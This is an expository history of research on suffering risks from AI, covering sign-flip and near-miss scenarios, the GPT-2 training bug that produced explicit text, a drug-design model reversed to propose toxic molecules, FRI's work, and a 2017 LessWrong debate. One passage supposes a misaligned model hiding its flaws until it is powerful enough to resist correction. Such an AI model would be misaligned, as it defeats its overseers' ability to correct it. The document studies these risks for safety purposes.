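In 2018, Tomasik published "Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence" on his Reducing Suffering website. He borrowed Yudkowsky's sign error, which he called SignFlip, and added a milder scenario, MisconfiguredMinds, in which people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

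These scenarios differ greatly in how much suffering they would contain. After a sign flip, the AI produces as much suffering as it can. In MisconfiguredMinds the suffering is incidental, so there would be far less of it per unit of energy, though a universe of severe mental illness would still be an s-risk by any definition. Tomasik hoped SignFlip was unrealistic, because computers can correct single-bit errors and several teams could specify the goals independently and compare results. He was somewhat more worried about human sign errors, and recalled getting physics problems right in college except for a minus sign. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, a member of Hillary Clinton's staff meant to warn colleagues that an email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The mistake gave hackers access to the campaign chairman's account, which a reply of gibberish would not have done.

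If sign flips are possible, spreading one's values can backfire. Someone who persuades humanity to care about insects also makes it more likely that an AI with reversed goals will torment insects. Tomasik calculated how likely a flip would have to be for this to matter. Let the greatest possible amount of suffering be 1, and suppose the future will contain 10⁻⁶ by default. An AI that cares about suffering can at best remove that 10⁻⁶, but it creates 1 if its sign flips. By this simple calculation, giving an AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is above one in a million.

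The same calculation is much less alarming for someone who mainly wants to create happiness, because by default the future contains only a small fraction of the happiness it could. If the best possible future is as good as the worst is bad, a classical utilitarian has to compare the chance of a flip with the chance of success, and a one-in-a-million chance of a flip matters very little. Tomasik joked that the safest view in a SignFlip scenario would be "positive utilitarianism", on which only happiness matters. If the sign of that goal were reversed, the AI would remove happiness but have no reason to cause pain. In MisconfiguredMinds, however, the safest goal is a negative utilitarian's, because a negative utilitarian would not ask for a universe full of minds.

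Tomasik compared the effect of alignment research, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend, to the Laffer curve in economics. A tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0%, and none at 100% if everybody stops working, so revenue peaks somewhere between. Similarly, the risk of a near miss would be about zero with no alignment research, because AI goals would be nothing like human values, and zero again with perfect research. Additional research therefore increases the risk up to some point and reduces it after that. Tomasik did not claim to know which side of the peak the world was on. He thought people who worried about near misses could do more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to change the amount of alignment research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* includes AI designs that make near misses less likely among its more robust proposals.

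Tomasik was less sure than Kruel or cousin_it that near misses were worse than indifference. He had argued for years that a paperclip maximizer might run simulations full of agony if they were useful to it, whereas the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might at least know never to create minds that are being eaten alive. Some near misses would also misunderstand consciousness and so create less of it than a successful AI would. On this view, the plain of indifferent AIs in cousin_it's landscape is already below zero, and parts of the pit of near misses may be no deeper. Tomasik thought that sign flips and similar but more realistic errors might still be devastating enough to make near misses worse overall, but he had no firm opinion.

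### The GPT-2 sign error

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, describes a sign error that happened at OpenAI in 2019. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in ways that people liked. Human raters compared samples, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and GPT-2 learned to write text with a high predicted rating.

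A model trained only to get high ratings may drift into strange text that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original GPT-2. If *r* is the predicted rating, *d* is the distance from the original model and *β* sets the size of the penalty, the model was supposed to maximize

*r* − *βd*.

While reorganizing the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the rating. On its own this would usually have produced gibberish, since there are many more ways to write badly than well. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was in effect maximizing −*r* − *βd*, and it wrote natural English that the raters would hate. Their instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when the training had finished.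 They suggested giving every rater a way to stop the process, like the cord that workers in Toyota factories can pull to halt the assembly line.

The accident fits Yudkowsky's principle closely. Raters had been instructed to treat one kind of text as especially bad, so the reversed model learned to write that kind of text. Without that instruction, the result would probably have been merely unpleasant. The accident also counters the objection that a reversed goal would only break the AI, because this model remained competent.

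Three years later, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described a deliberate and more disturbing reversal in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They took software for designing medicines, which normally penalizes molecules it predicts to be toxic, and made it reward toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted would be more toxic than VX. The researchers did not make any of them. As with GPT-2, the knowledge that kept the system safe also made the reversed version effective. Later experiments on "emergent misalignment" found that a model can become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples, without any sign error.

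None of these systems could have caused anything like an s-risk, and people could see what had gone wrong in each by reading its output. This is a problem for SignFlip as a prediction, because an error in training would make a model conspicuously awful long before it was powerful enough to resist correction, unless it learned to hide this or became powerful within a single unattended run. A cosmic ray after training is an even less likely cause, at least for models like today's, because their goals, so far as they have any, are spread across billions of numbers rather than set by a single minus sign that a stray particle could flip.

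## The Foundational Research Institute and the naming of s-risks, 2013 to 2017

Until 2013, no organization existed mainly to study futures full of suffering. Tomasik had written most of his essays while he was a student or working for Microsoft. According to Timelines, he started a Facebook poll on July 11, 2013, to choose a name for a new research group. The Foundational Research Institute began work that month. Over the next four years, its researchers named s-risks and tried to work out what anyone could do about them.

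### From volunteers to a Berlin office

Volunteers did all the institute's work in 2013, so it had no expenses, and in 2014 it spent $28,422, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*. GBS Schweiz's *Brian Tomasik* describes Tomasik as the institute's director. GBS Schweiz, the Swiss chapter of a German humanist foundation, ran the institute's activities in 2015 with another association, Effective Altruism Switzerland. That November it handed its activities and money to the new Effective Altruism Foundation, as the foundation's *ANBI Information* explains. The institute became one of the foundation's projects.

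The Effective Altruism Foundation had many other projects. It campaigned for a Swiss ban on factory farming and raised money through professional poker, and some of the poker money went to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes. In 2016 it opened a headquarters in Berlin and grew from 13 to more than 25 full-time positions, according to its *Our plans for 2017*. A year later, it concluded in its *Annual Review 2017* that it had grown too fast. The research institute was still small. The *Effective Altruism Foundation update* of December 2017 gives it a budget of 318,188 Swiss francs for the next year, a third of the foundation's total, and five to nine full-time staff.

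At the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), Lukas Gloor wrote about ethics and AI, Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein about decision theory, and Tobias Baumann about which s-risks deserved priority. Kaj Sotala had worked for MIRI before he joined FRI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. In 2015 he won one of the Future of Life Institute's first grants for AI safety research. By 2017 Max Daniel was FRI's executive director.

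### Making a failed AI less harmful

At first the institute spent much of its effort on whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad from the standpoint of reducing suffering. The question was hard because such work might prevent some terrible outcomes but make near misses more likely. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, concluded that it might also be the wrong question, because AI safety includes many kinds of work, and one can support the kinds that prevent the most suffering without judging them all together. He credited Tomasik with the paper's central idea.

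Gloor pointed out that a utopia requires several things to go right. The right people have to build the first superintelligence, know how to give it values, have a good description of those values, and protect the AI against errors that are hard to foresee. If each had an independent 70% chance, all four would go right only about 24% of the time.

What happens in the other 76% then matters a great deal. Suppose that a tenth of failures lead to astronomical suffering and that successes never do, so the total risk is 7.6%. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point lowers this risk by 0.1 points, while reducing the share of failures that go terribly from 10% to 9% lowers it by 0.76 points. Gloor called measures of the second kind "fail-safe", meaning that they reduce the suffering an AI would cause if people lost control of it. He thought they might also be easier, because they only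 have to rule out the worst outcomes. That doesn't follow from these numbers, since one of the one-point changes might be much harder to achieve than the other.

Gloor thought people could give an AI exactly the goals they wanted and still cause an s-risk, for example if they did not care about nonhuman minds or wanted to punish sinners forever. They might also give every living person a galaxy to rule as they liked, and some of those people would be psychopaths. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a more recent paper, similarly argues that an AI aligned with present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent.

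In discussing AIs that nobody controls, Gloor used an idea of Shulman's. Every computer that a paperclip maximizer builds for research uses material that could have become paperclips. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, has no other use for the rest of the galaxy once it has taken the obvious precautions. It could devote all of that material to studying remote threats, perhaps by simulating the evolution of hostile aliens. If the simulated creatures can suffer, the protector may cause more suffering than the maximizer.

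An AI that cares only about its own reward signal would be in much the same position as the protector. Gloor therefore suggested that safety work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, might be especially valuable. But he noted that protectors might be easier to bargain with, because they would lose little by giving away most of a galaxy. The argument also depends on the protector continuing to find computations worth running, however tiny the benefit.

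He proposed two main kinds of safeguard:

- **Backup goals.** The AI has a second, simpler goal that takes over if the first fails certain safety checks. People with different values would have to agree on the checks, and the checks would have to work in an AI that already had something wrong with it.
- **Dummy goals.** Researchers test early systems only on goals that are easy to program, useful for measuring progress and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly becomes superintelligent.

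Backup goals suit teams that already worry about safety, while dummy goals are meant for teams that don't, though Gloor admitted that it would be hard to get such teams to adopt anything. He also wanted researchers to compare methods of giving an AI values by how bad the result would be if each failed at its weakest point, and to begin with the least dangerous method. In its plans for 2017, the foundation listed suffering-focused AI safety first among the institute's research areas.

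### The essay of September 2016

Gloor's paper used the cumbersome phrase "risks of astronomical disvalue". Three months later he and David Althaus published *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which introduced "suffering risks" and "s-risks" as counterparts to existential risks and x-risks. They wrote in a footnote that Tomasik had "essentially coined the term" in his essay on astronomical future suffering. The new name made Tomasik's concern easier to discuss alongside extinction. It spread mainly after Daniel's talk in June 2017.

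In 2017 Daniel and other members of the institute defined s-risks as risks of suffering that would vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. The essay's current text, last edited in August 2019, instead compares that suffering with the future suffering that one should expect and could still influence.

The newer definition reserves the term for events that would add substantially to total future suffering. Anyone who mainly wants to reduce future suffering therefore has a strong reason to work on any s-risk that people can do something about. But this is partly true by definition, so the claim that s-risks should be a priority is less informative than it was. Whether an event counts as an s-risk also depends on how much suffering one otherwise expects. If an event would create 10²⁵ miserable beings, someone who otherwise expects 10²⁰ will call it an s-risk, while someone who expects 10³⁵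 may consider it negligible.

Althaus and Gloor's own example, in which 10²⁵ unhappy beings live among 10³⁵ happy ones, fits the older definition better. The newer definition requires knowing how much other suffering to expect, which the example doesn't specify.

### Why the risks seemed neglected

Althaus and Gloor complained that people discussed the future as if it could only bring utopia or extinction. They cited the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which described its subject as "human extinction-level risks", although Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers much more.

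Their explanation was largely psychological. People tend to overestimate how likely good things are and to believe what they want to be true. Thinking about enormous suffering every day is depressing, while working toward a utopia is inspiring. Preventing extinction also appeals to the wish to save oneself and one's family. The victims of an s-risk would live far in the future, and many might be small or strange minds that are hard to sympathize with.

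These are plausible reasons for neglect, but they don't show that the risks are large. Someone who imagines dystopias every day could also come to overestimate the risks.

The essay has a better argument against extreme optimism. Some well-known effective altruists had privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. But if there is a 99% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of a bad one with as much suffering as the good one has happiness, expected happiness is only 99 times expected suffering. For the ratio to reach a million to one, the chance of the bad future has to be below about one in a million, and few people could justify so much confidence about events so far away.

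Althaus and Gloor counted extreme happiness and extreme suffering as about equally important, and on that basis accepted that the future holds more happiness than suffering in expectation, plausibly quite a bit more. They were less sure about the median future, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios that contain vast amounts of it.

They also argued that the combined probability of s-risks could be high even if each scenario is improbable. With ten independent scenarios that each have a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is about 18%. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. But the scenarios in the essay are not independent. Suffering subroutines, ancestor simulations and worker robots all require that artificial minds can suffer, so if they can't, all three are ruled out. In the extreme case,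 where either all ten scenarios happen or none do, the chance of at least one is still 2%.

The essay supports its claim that few people were working on the problem by saying that the institute was the only organization focused mainly on s-risks. It adds that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had made valuable contributions, and thanks Shulman and Bostrom in particular. The Center for Reducing Suffering has since joined the field, but *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* still argues that people who work on AI policy have given suffering comparatively little attention.

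### Are there more ways for a mind to suffer?

Althaus and Gloor admitted in a footnote that an AI that doesn't care about suffering might create happy minds by accident as easily as miserable ones, but they gave a reason to expect more miserable ones. Human values are complex, so only a small fraction of possible arrangements of matter would contain anything we value highly. They thought more arrangements would contain strong suffering or something else we strongly disvalue. If so, a process that ignores our values is more likely to produce the bad arrangements by chance.

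Their example was a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms when particles come together by chance and then quickly falls apart. Many people would not care much if it felt intense happiness for a few seconds, because the feeling would have no connection to a life or to anything real. But many of them would be concerned if it felt agony instead.

The example works only for people who have these reactions. Someone who thinks happiness is good wherever it occurs should care about both brains, so the example gives them no reason to think valuable arrangements are rarer. For everyone else, the argument is about what they value, and it would hold even if AIs created equal numbers of happy and miserable moments.

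Counting arrangements is also not enough to estimate probabilities, because an AI doesn't pick arrangements of matter at random. If there are a thousand designs for a miserable worker and only one for a happy worker, but the happy one is slightly faster, the AI will build the happy one every time. The count would matter only if the AI's choice had nothing to do with how its workers felt and the AI was equally likely to find each design.

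In its research plans for 2018, the institute listed as an open question whether the fragility of value also implies a "fragility of disvalue". If extreme suffering also depends on many details being right, most random changes to a mind will destroy its capacity for suffering along with its capacity for happiness.

### What a superintelligence could prevent

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017), published in the journal *Informatica*, is the institute's fullest account of s-risks from these years. It begins with evidence that people consider some lives worse than death. In one study, most of the seriously ill hospital patients said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed would each be worse than death. The patients may not have lived with the conditions they were judging, but some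 people in countries that allow euthanasia have chosen to die.

Sotala and Gloor then distinguished outcomes by how many people suffer and for how long:

| Outcome | What happens | How a classical utilitarian would see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, part of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history combined | Bad, but possibly acceptable for the sake of even more happiness |
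| Net suffering | At some time, mostly miserable lives outnumber mostly happy ones | Bad, but possibly acceptable if happy lives outnumber them later |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Mostly miserable lives outnumber mostly happy ones over all of time | Unacceptable |

The two "net" categories are based on the number of lives, regardless of how strongly people feel. A future where 60% of people are mildly happy and 40% are in agony fits neither category, although a classical utilitarian would probably think it worse than nothing.

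Some s-risks could arise without a superintelligence. Competition might force people to give up what they value or fall behind those who do. For example, if anxious or unhappy minds were the most productive workers, an economy of uploads might consist mostly of such minds. The economist Robin Hanson had described a world of hardworking uploads who are generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor replied that this relies on happiness and productivity happening to coincide.

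They added that many things have to go right for a person to be happy, and that bad events affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. As counterevidence, they cited a study that found slum dwellers in Calcutta more satisfied with their lives than one might expect. But they noted that life satisfaction is different from having few painful feelings, so the study does not settle how much these people suffer.

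Technology could also give cruel people new powers. A society might keep criminals alive forever to punish them, or build games full of conscious characters for players to kill. One player may kill thousands of opponents in an ordinary computer game, so a popular game with conscious opponents could have far more victims than players. Sotala and Gloor pointed out that Romans watched gladiators die for entertainment, and that many people today want criminals to suffer.

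A superintelligence could stop all of this if it became what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker with nobody above it. It could enforce limits on competition that everyone wanted but nobody could adopt alone without falling behind, and it could forbid torture everywhere. But the same power would mean that no one could stop it if its goals were bad.

### What a superintelligence could cause

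Sotala and Gloor discussed suffering subroutines, mind crime and near misses, using Bostrom's term "flawed realization" for the last of these. They took several of the scenarios from Gloor's 2016 paper and added a reason why an AI's workers might have more bad feelings than good ones.

The reason comes from the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions push people toward a specific response, such as running away or getting rid of something disgusting. Positive emotions make people play and explore, which gradually builds up their skills, health and friendships. A superintelligence might want its workers to respond quickly to problems but have no use for workers who make friends or gather resources of their own. It might then give them fear and disgust without joy. This is speculative, since an AI might not need emotions to get either result, but it answers Shulman's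 point that subroutines could just as well be happy.

Even an AI that valued happiness might create robot workers that suffer. If it wanted to fill the universe with happy minds, every delay would mean fewer of them, so it might build the robots before finding a painless design. Gloor had suggested in 2016 that such an AI could avoid most of this suffering by giving up a fairly small share of the happiness it would otherwise create, for example no more than 15%.

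Sotala and Gloor illustrated near misses with a historical example. Some doctors in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause women to have "improper" sexual dreams, which the doctors thought were more important to avoid than the pain. An AI that learned its values from human records might give too much weight to an attitude like this and enforce it forever.

### The recommended work

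The paper first recommends ordinary AI alignment research, since few people want astronomical suffering and an AI that shared their values would try to prevent it. The near-miss argument suggests a less favorable view of alignment work. Sotala and Gloor accepted that a small error in a recipe for utopia could be worse than an AI with completely different goals, but they did not estimate how often alignment research would lead to such an error. They also favored measures against arms races, because a race would give developers less time for safety.

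They therefore also recommended Gloor's safeguards and Yudkowsky's principle of keeping an AI's design far from any that would cause a fate worse than death. They warned that reducing suffering could be a risky backup goal in a world with several superintelligences, because the others could threaten to create suffering whenever they wanted something from the AI with that goal. A backup goal unrelated to suffering would give them less to threaten it with.

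Finally, they wanted more research on s-risks themselves. Economics, game theory and decision theory might help with extortion, and studies of how brains and programs produce suffering could show how likely suffering subroutines are. An indifferent AI will create less suffering by accident if suffering requires something specific, such as a certain kind of self-model, than if very simple programs can suffer.

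### Mike Johnson's objection

On July 20, 2017 (the date given in Timelines), Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute published a long criticism of the Foundational Research Institute on the Effective Altruism Forum. He liked its goal and its people, but thought its view of consciousness made the goal impossible to reach.

The view was mainly Tomasik's. He holds that consciousness is nothing more than the processes that go on in a mind, and that "conscious" is a vague word for some of them, much as "alive" is a vague word for some chemical systems. On this view, whether a borderline system suffers is partly for us to decide. Johnson objected that if there is no fact of the matter, nobody can settle a disagreement. Tomasik thought that many animals suffer terribly, while Yudkowsky was confident that they are not conscious. If the theory could not resolve a dispute about dogs and monkeys,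 Johnson saw no hope that it could resolve one about AIs.

Johnson also asked readers to imagine shaking a bag of popcorn. With a contrived enough scheme for matching the popcorn's movements to the steps of a program, one could say that the bag had simulated someone being tortured. Under a different scheme, the same movements would match a different program. He argued that no objective fact determines which computation a physical object is performing, so if suffering is a kind of computation, no objective fact determines whether the object suffers.

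Tomasik and Daniel read drafts of the criticism, and Johnson included some of their replies. Daniel pointed out that "table" is vague too, and nobody thinks this makes it impossible to talk about tables. Johnson answered that people use "table" in familiar situations, whereas the institute wanted to apply "suffering" to simulated brains and video game characters, where ordinary usage gives little guidance. Tomasik said that we can judge definitions of consciousness, like definitions of justice, by how well they fit our feelings of empathy, our principles and what we know from cognitive science. Johnson thought that hoping people would come to agree this way assumed there was an objective truth to agree on.

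Tomasik's reply about the popcorn was that some interpretations of a physical system are more natural and useful than others. This seems a good answer for the extreme cases. Knowing which program a laptop is running lets us predict what it will do next, while the scheme for the popcorn has to be invented afterward and can't be used to predict anything. The reply helps less with a simple subroutine, because everyone may agree on what it does and still disagree about whether it suffers.

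The objection therefore matters more for some s-risks than for others. Almost anyone who thinks software can be conscious will agree that a detailed simulation of a person being burned alive would suffer, so people can work on preventing such simulations without an exact definition. But estimates of total suffering may depend mostly on huge numbers of simple processes, and in Tomasik's view, how much those processes suffer is partly up to whoever is counting. Johnson thought this was dangerous in a group that considered eliminating suffering extremely important, because people who can define suffering for themselves can justify almost anything.

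Johnson acknowledged that many people at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy had similar views of consciousness, and said he had singled out the Foundational Research Institute partly because Tomasik had explained his views so clearly. Johnson's own group assumed that a mathematical object could represent each experience exactly, and proposed that the more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience. He called this a risky prediction that might be wrong. Researchers could test it by comparing predictions from brain scans with what people report feeling, but a suffering subroutine might be unable to report anything.

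## LessWrong's debate of June 2017

In June 2017 Max Daniel, the executive director of the Foundational Research Institute, gave a talk on s-risks at EA Global Boston, an effective altruism conference. His colleague Kaj Sotala linked to the written version on LessWrong, where it drew 106 comments, compared with four for the 2016 essay that named s-risks.

### Daniel's talk

Daniel opened with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta is an upload who refuses to run her owner's smart home as a virtual butler. To break her will, a man named Matt speeds up time for her, so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. If six months passed for her in every five seconds of his time, her device could produce about three million years of solitary confinement in one year.

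One suffering upload is not an s-risk, but Daniel chose the story because the victim is software and because Matt isn't a sadist and only wants Greta to obey.

Daniel then compared risks by severity and scope, as on Bostrom's grid. A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people. Being tortured for the rest of one's life is worse. He suggested that the life of a chicken in a battery cage is also worse than a fatal crash, since it would be better not to bring such a chicken into existence. S-risks are about as severe as factory farming but could affect beings across the universe. In the written version, Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, he calls them the worst existential risks because he defines them as having the greatest severity and scope.

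He warned his audience not to conclude from this that preventing s-risks is the best thing anyone can do. Working on them would be pointless if they could not happen or if nobody could do anything about them. He therefore considered how likely they are, how tractable they are (how much people can do to prevent them) and how neglected they are.

Daniel argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. People judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can remember an example, so they tend to underestimate the probability of events that have never happened. The main s-risks require both superintelligent AI and software that can suffer, and he thought there were independent reasons to expect each. In the transcript of the talk, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Daniel was asked why an AI would create programs that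 suffer. He answered that developers already train programs with reward signals. He doubted that current programs suffer much, but thought later ones trained in a similar way might.

He agreed that hardly anyone would cause astronomical suffering for its own sake, but he thought it could happen by accident. The first sentient programs might be unable to tell anyone that they were suffering, or a paperclip maximizer might run sentient simulations for research. Such suffering could also result from conflict, since countries wage wars without valuing the bloodshed.

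Daniel concluded that anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks has the burden of proof. That is too strong, because an s-risk requires extra assumptions, and each one lowers its probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an uncontrolled AI kills everyone, a 50% chance that software can suffer, and a 10% chance that such an AI would then run enough suffering programs to count as an s-risk. This kind of s-risk would then have a probability of 0.5%, a twentieth of the probability of extinction. Conflict and human cruelty would add to the total, but Daniel did not estimate by how much.

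On tractability, he admitted that nobody had found a very good way to reduce s-risks, but thought some work on AI safety and policy already reduced them. As a toy example, he imagined making every superintelligent AI shut down after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction but would end any long-lasting s-risk. Disaster shelters, by contrast, might save humanity without making its future any better. He also worried that s-risks might sound too strange to attract money. But ten years earlier most people had dismissed or ridiculed the dangers of superintelligent AI, and by 2017 Bill Gates had endorsed a book about them.

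**Neglectedness.** Daniel argued, as the 2016 essay had, that hardly anyone outside his institute focused on s-risks.

He ended by comparing the future to a long drive toward weather that could be anything from a hellish thunderstorm to a beautiful summer day. He wanted to avoid framing the future as a simple choice between extinction and utopia. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly argues against treating the future as either lost or nearly as good as possible, partly because different groups may divide its resources among themselves.

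### Why the talk drew more comments than the essay

The user cousin_it, who had helped sharpen the near-miss argument in 2012, called the talk the most important thing they had read on LessWrong in a long time. David Althaus, a coauthor of the 2016 essay, noted that the essay's content was similar to the talk's and asked whether cousin_it had missed the essay or whether it had failed to get the idea across. cousin_it replied that they had seen similar articles before, but this was "the first one that shook me".

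Another user, casebash, suggested some reasons. Earlier articles had used forbidding terms such as "computronium" and "the two-envelopes problem". Daniel's title, unlike the essay's, included the catchy word "s-risks". A person could also read the essay's summary, introduction and conclusion without learning that its authors thought s-risks far more important than other risks.

Lukas Gloor, the other coauthor, replied that this was deliberate. He was confident that s-risks should come first only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness, so he and Althaus had presented several points of view and avoided very strong claims. He was still concerned that readers had missed how important the subject was.

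The title probably helped, since it put the word "worst" in front of people who already cared about existential risk. The plainness of the talk may have helped too, though this is less certain. One reader, who thought it useless to generalize from fiction, gave up before finding a definition, so Daniel added one at the top. The comparison with factory farming annoyed others. One, who considered factory farming an efficient way to produce food, thought the sentence belonged in "the loony bin". Brian Tomasik explained that "severe" referred to how bad things were for each individual, but this did not persuade readers who were unconcerned about chickens.

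A simpler explanation is that cousin_it was a well-known user who made a startling claim and asked for counterarguments. Most of the 106 comments are replies to cousin_it or replies to those replies. If the same comment had appeared under the 2016 essay, that discussion might have been long too.

### A million times worse?

If an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, cousin_it asked, why shouldn't everyone work on s-risks? Daniel had not mentioned a factor of a million.

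Paul Christiano agreed that anyone who accepted the factor should work mainly on s-risks, but he did not accept it. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available ways of preventing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. By these estimates, work on s-risks should come first only if an s-risk is more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction.

For a classical utilitarian, replacing a happy future with an equally intense miserable one is only twice as bad as extinction, so work to prevent extinction would be 500 times as valuable as work on s-risks. Someone with an exchange rate of *r* would consider the miserable future 1 + *r* times as bad as extinction if the future they otherwise expect contains no suffering. They should then put s-risks first if *r* is above 999. But if one being in a hundred would suffer in the expected future, extinction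 is a smaller loss to them, and an *r* of about 90 is enough. Christiano's guesses therefore count against s-risk work for most people, but someone whose exchange rate is well below a million could still put s-risks first.

Christiano also distinguished optimized suffering, where someone arranges matter to produce as much suffering as possible, from suffering that is a by-product of something else. He thought even a negative utilitarian should care only about the optimized kind, presumably because there would be so much more of it. Most of Daniel's scenarios did not seem likely to him to lead to optimized suffering, but conflict might if it involved extortion. His best idea for direct action was to make civilization less vulnerable to extortion, although he thought this less urgent than AI alignment. Studying s-risks and looking for better ways to prevent them seemed more worthwhile to him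 than any direct measure then known.

Daniel's institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, later moved partway toward Christiano's view of the probabilities. In its beginner's guide, it concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. This is compatible with Daniel's claim if milder s-risks are common, but most of the expected suffering may come from the worst ones.

cousin_it defended the factor of a million by arguing that suffering is easier to create than anything humans value. Pain exists entirely inside a mind, whereas people also want things to be true of the world around them. Wei Dai replied that "easier to achieve" doesn't mean that the greatest possible amount is larger. The extra things people value might be complicated without requiring much matter or energy.

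Althaus added that a good future requires many things to go right at once, including an end to pain, boredom, injustice and loneliness, while any of several failures could lead to dystopia. But the difficulty of creating utopia is weak evidence that s-risks are likely, because a future free of pain but full of injustice would be neither a utopia nor an s-risk.

Someone else doubted that s-risks were likely because designing a world to torment people, like designing a friendly one, would require a detailed understanding of human values. The user Viliam answered that only the greatest possible suffering would require this, and that filling space with people living in bad conditions and stopping them from leaving would be enough to create an astronomical amount. Viliam's example was an "immortal Pol Pot with space travel".

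The user tristanm thought conflict was the most plausible route to an s-risk, but expected one superintelligence to defeat its rivals quickly. Sotala was less sure, noting that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees, yet no single human has taken over.

### Averaging ratios

Christiano's other objection was mathematical. A person unsure how to weigh suffering might reason that a 50% chance that s-risks are two million times worse than extinction makes them at least a million times worse in expectation. This reasoning averages the ratios given by different theories, but Christiano said the relevant number is the average badness of an s-risk divided by the average badness of extinction.

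Suppose that someone gives equal probability to two moral theories, and that both assign the s-risk a badness of 2,000,000:

| | Badness of extinction | Badness of the s-risk | S-risk divided by extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical utilitarianism | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 |
| Suffering-focused theory | 1 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Average | 500,000.5 | 2,000,000 | about 4 |

The average of the two ratios is 1,000,001, but the ratio of the averages is only about 4. The suffering-focused theory has such a large ratio because it gives extinction almost no weight; the s-risk is no worse under it than under classical utilitarianism. With a ratio of 4 and Christiano's factor of 1,000, preventing extinction is 250 times as valuable as preventing the s-risk.

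However, this result depends on the choice of units, which can change without altering either theory's ranking of outcomes. If extinction instead has a badness of 1 on both theories, the s-risk has a badness of 2 on one theory and 2,000,000 on the other. The ratio of the averages is then 1,000,001, and s-risks should come first by a factor of about 1,000.

Christiano had cited a post on this problem, Tomasik's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering. Tomasik gives the example of Jim, who has a happy life until he dies painfully of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian values Jim's happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. A negative utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness ten to one, which one could write as +10 and −100 or as +0.1 and −1. If each theory has a 50% chance of being right, Jim's life has an expected value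 of −40.5 with the first pair and +4.05 with the second. Tomasik concludes that there is no correct way to put two moral theories on one scale. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which supporters of each theory bargain over how to use one's resources.

Christiano was right that the average of the ratios proves nothing, but the ratio of the averages has no definite value until someone decides how to compare the theories.

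The difficulty disappears when the uncertainty is about facts and the person has a single standard of value. Christiano thought there was probably more than a 25% chance that resources could produce good experiences as efficiently as bad ones. Suppose the worst future is worth −1,000,000, and the best is worth +1,000,000 if good experiences turn out to be as efficient and only +1 otherwise. With a 25% chance that they are, the best future has an expected value of about 250,000. Replacing it with the worst future would lose about 1,250,000, five times as much as replacing it with extinction. A 25% chance that Shulman was right about pleasure and pain therefore reduces the factor from a million to about five.

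cousin_it was not persuaded. The engineered minds that could enjoy themselves so efficiently might be too strange for humans to value, and cousin_it felt no great moral uncertainty about human suffering on a vast scale. Christiano answered that suffering-focused utilitarians often dismiss animals' wish to go on living as a product of evolution, but evolution also gave us our horror of intense suffering. If its origin discredits one attitude, it should discredit the other.

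### Wei Dai's case for surviving first

Dai had always assumed that preventing astronomical suffering would eventually require a Friendly AI. It could spread through the universe, stop any suffering aliens might otherwise cause, and perhaps bargain with distant civilizations to reduce suffering elsewhere. Working on s-risks would then differ little from working on other existential risks, although he thought the field might have grown large enough for some people to specialize.

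Christiano asked whether a person concerned only with suffering should want more civilizations like this. He thought the most likely reason to create suffering was to threaten someone who hated it. A civilization that hates suffering can prevent some of it, but its existence also gives others a reason to threaten to create more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a civilization prevents 10 units of suffering but attracts a threat to create 40. If the extortionist has a 20% chance of carrying out the threat, the civilization reduces expected suffering by 2 units. If the chance is 30%, it increases expected suffering by 2 units.

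Dai saw no point in trying to answer the question yet, because people would probably get it wrong until they knew much more about decision theory, ethics and how to make progress in philosophy. He wanted civilization to survive until somebody could answer such questions correctly and act on the answers. A well-designed Friendly AI could take its time considering the question, and if it found that civilizations that hate suffering cause more of it, it could keep humanity from becoming such a civilization. He asked why the AI would be too late to act on that discovery if people in 2017 were not.

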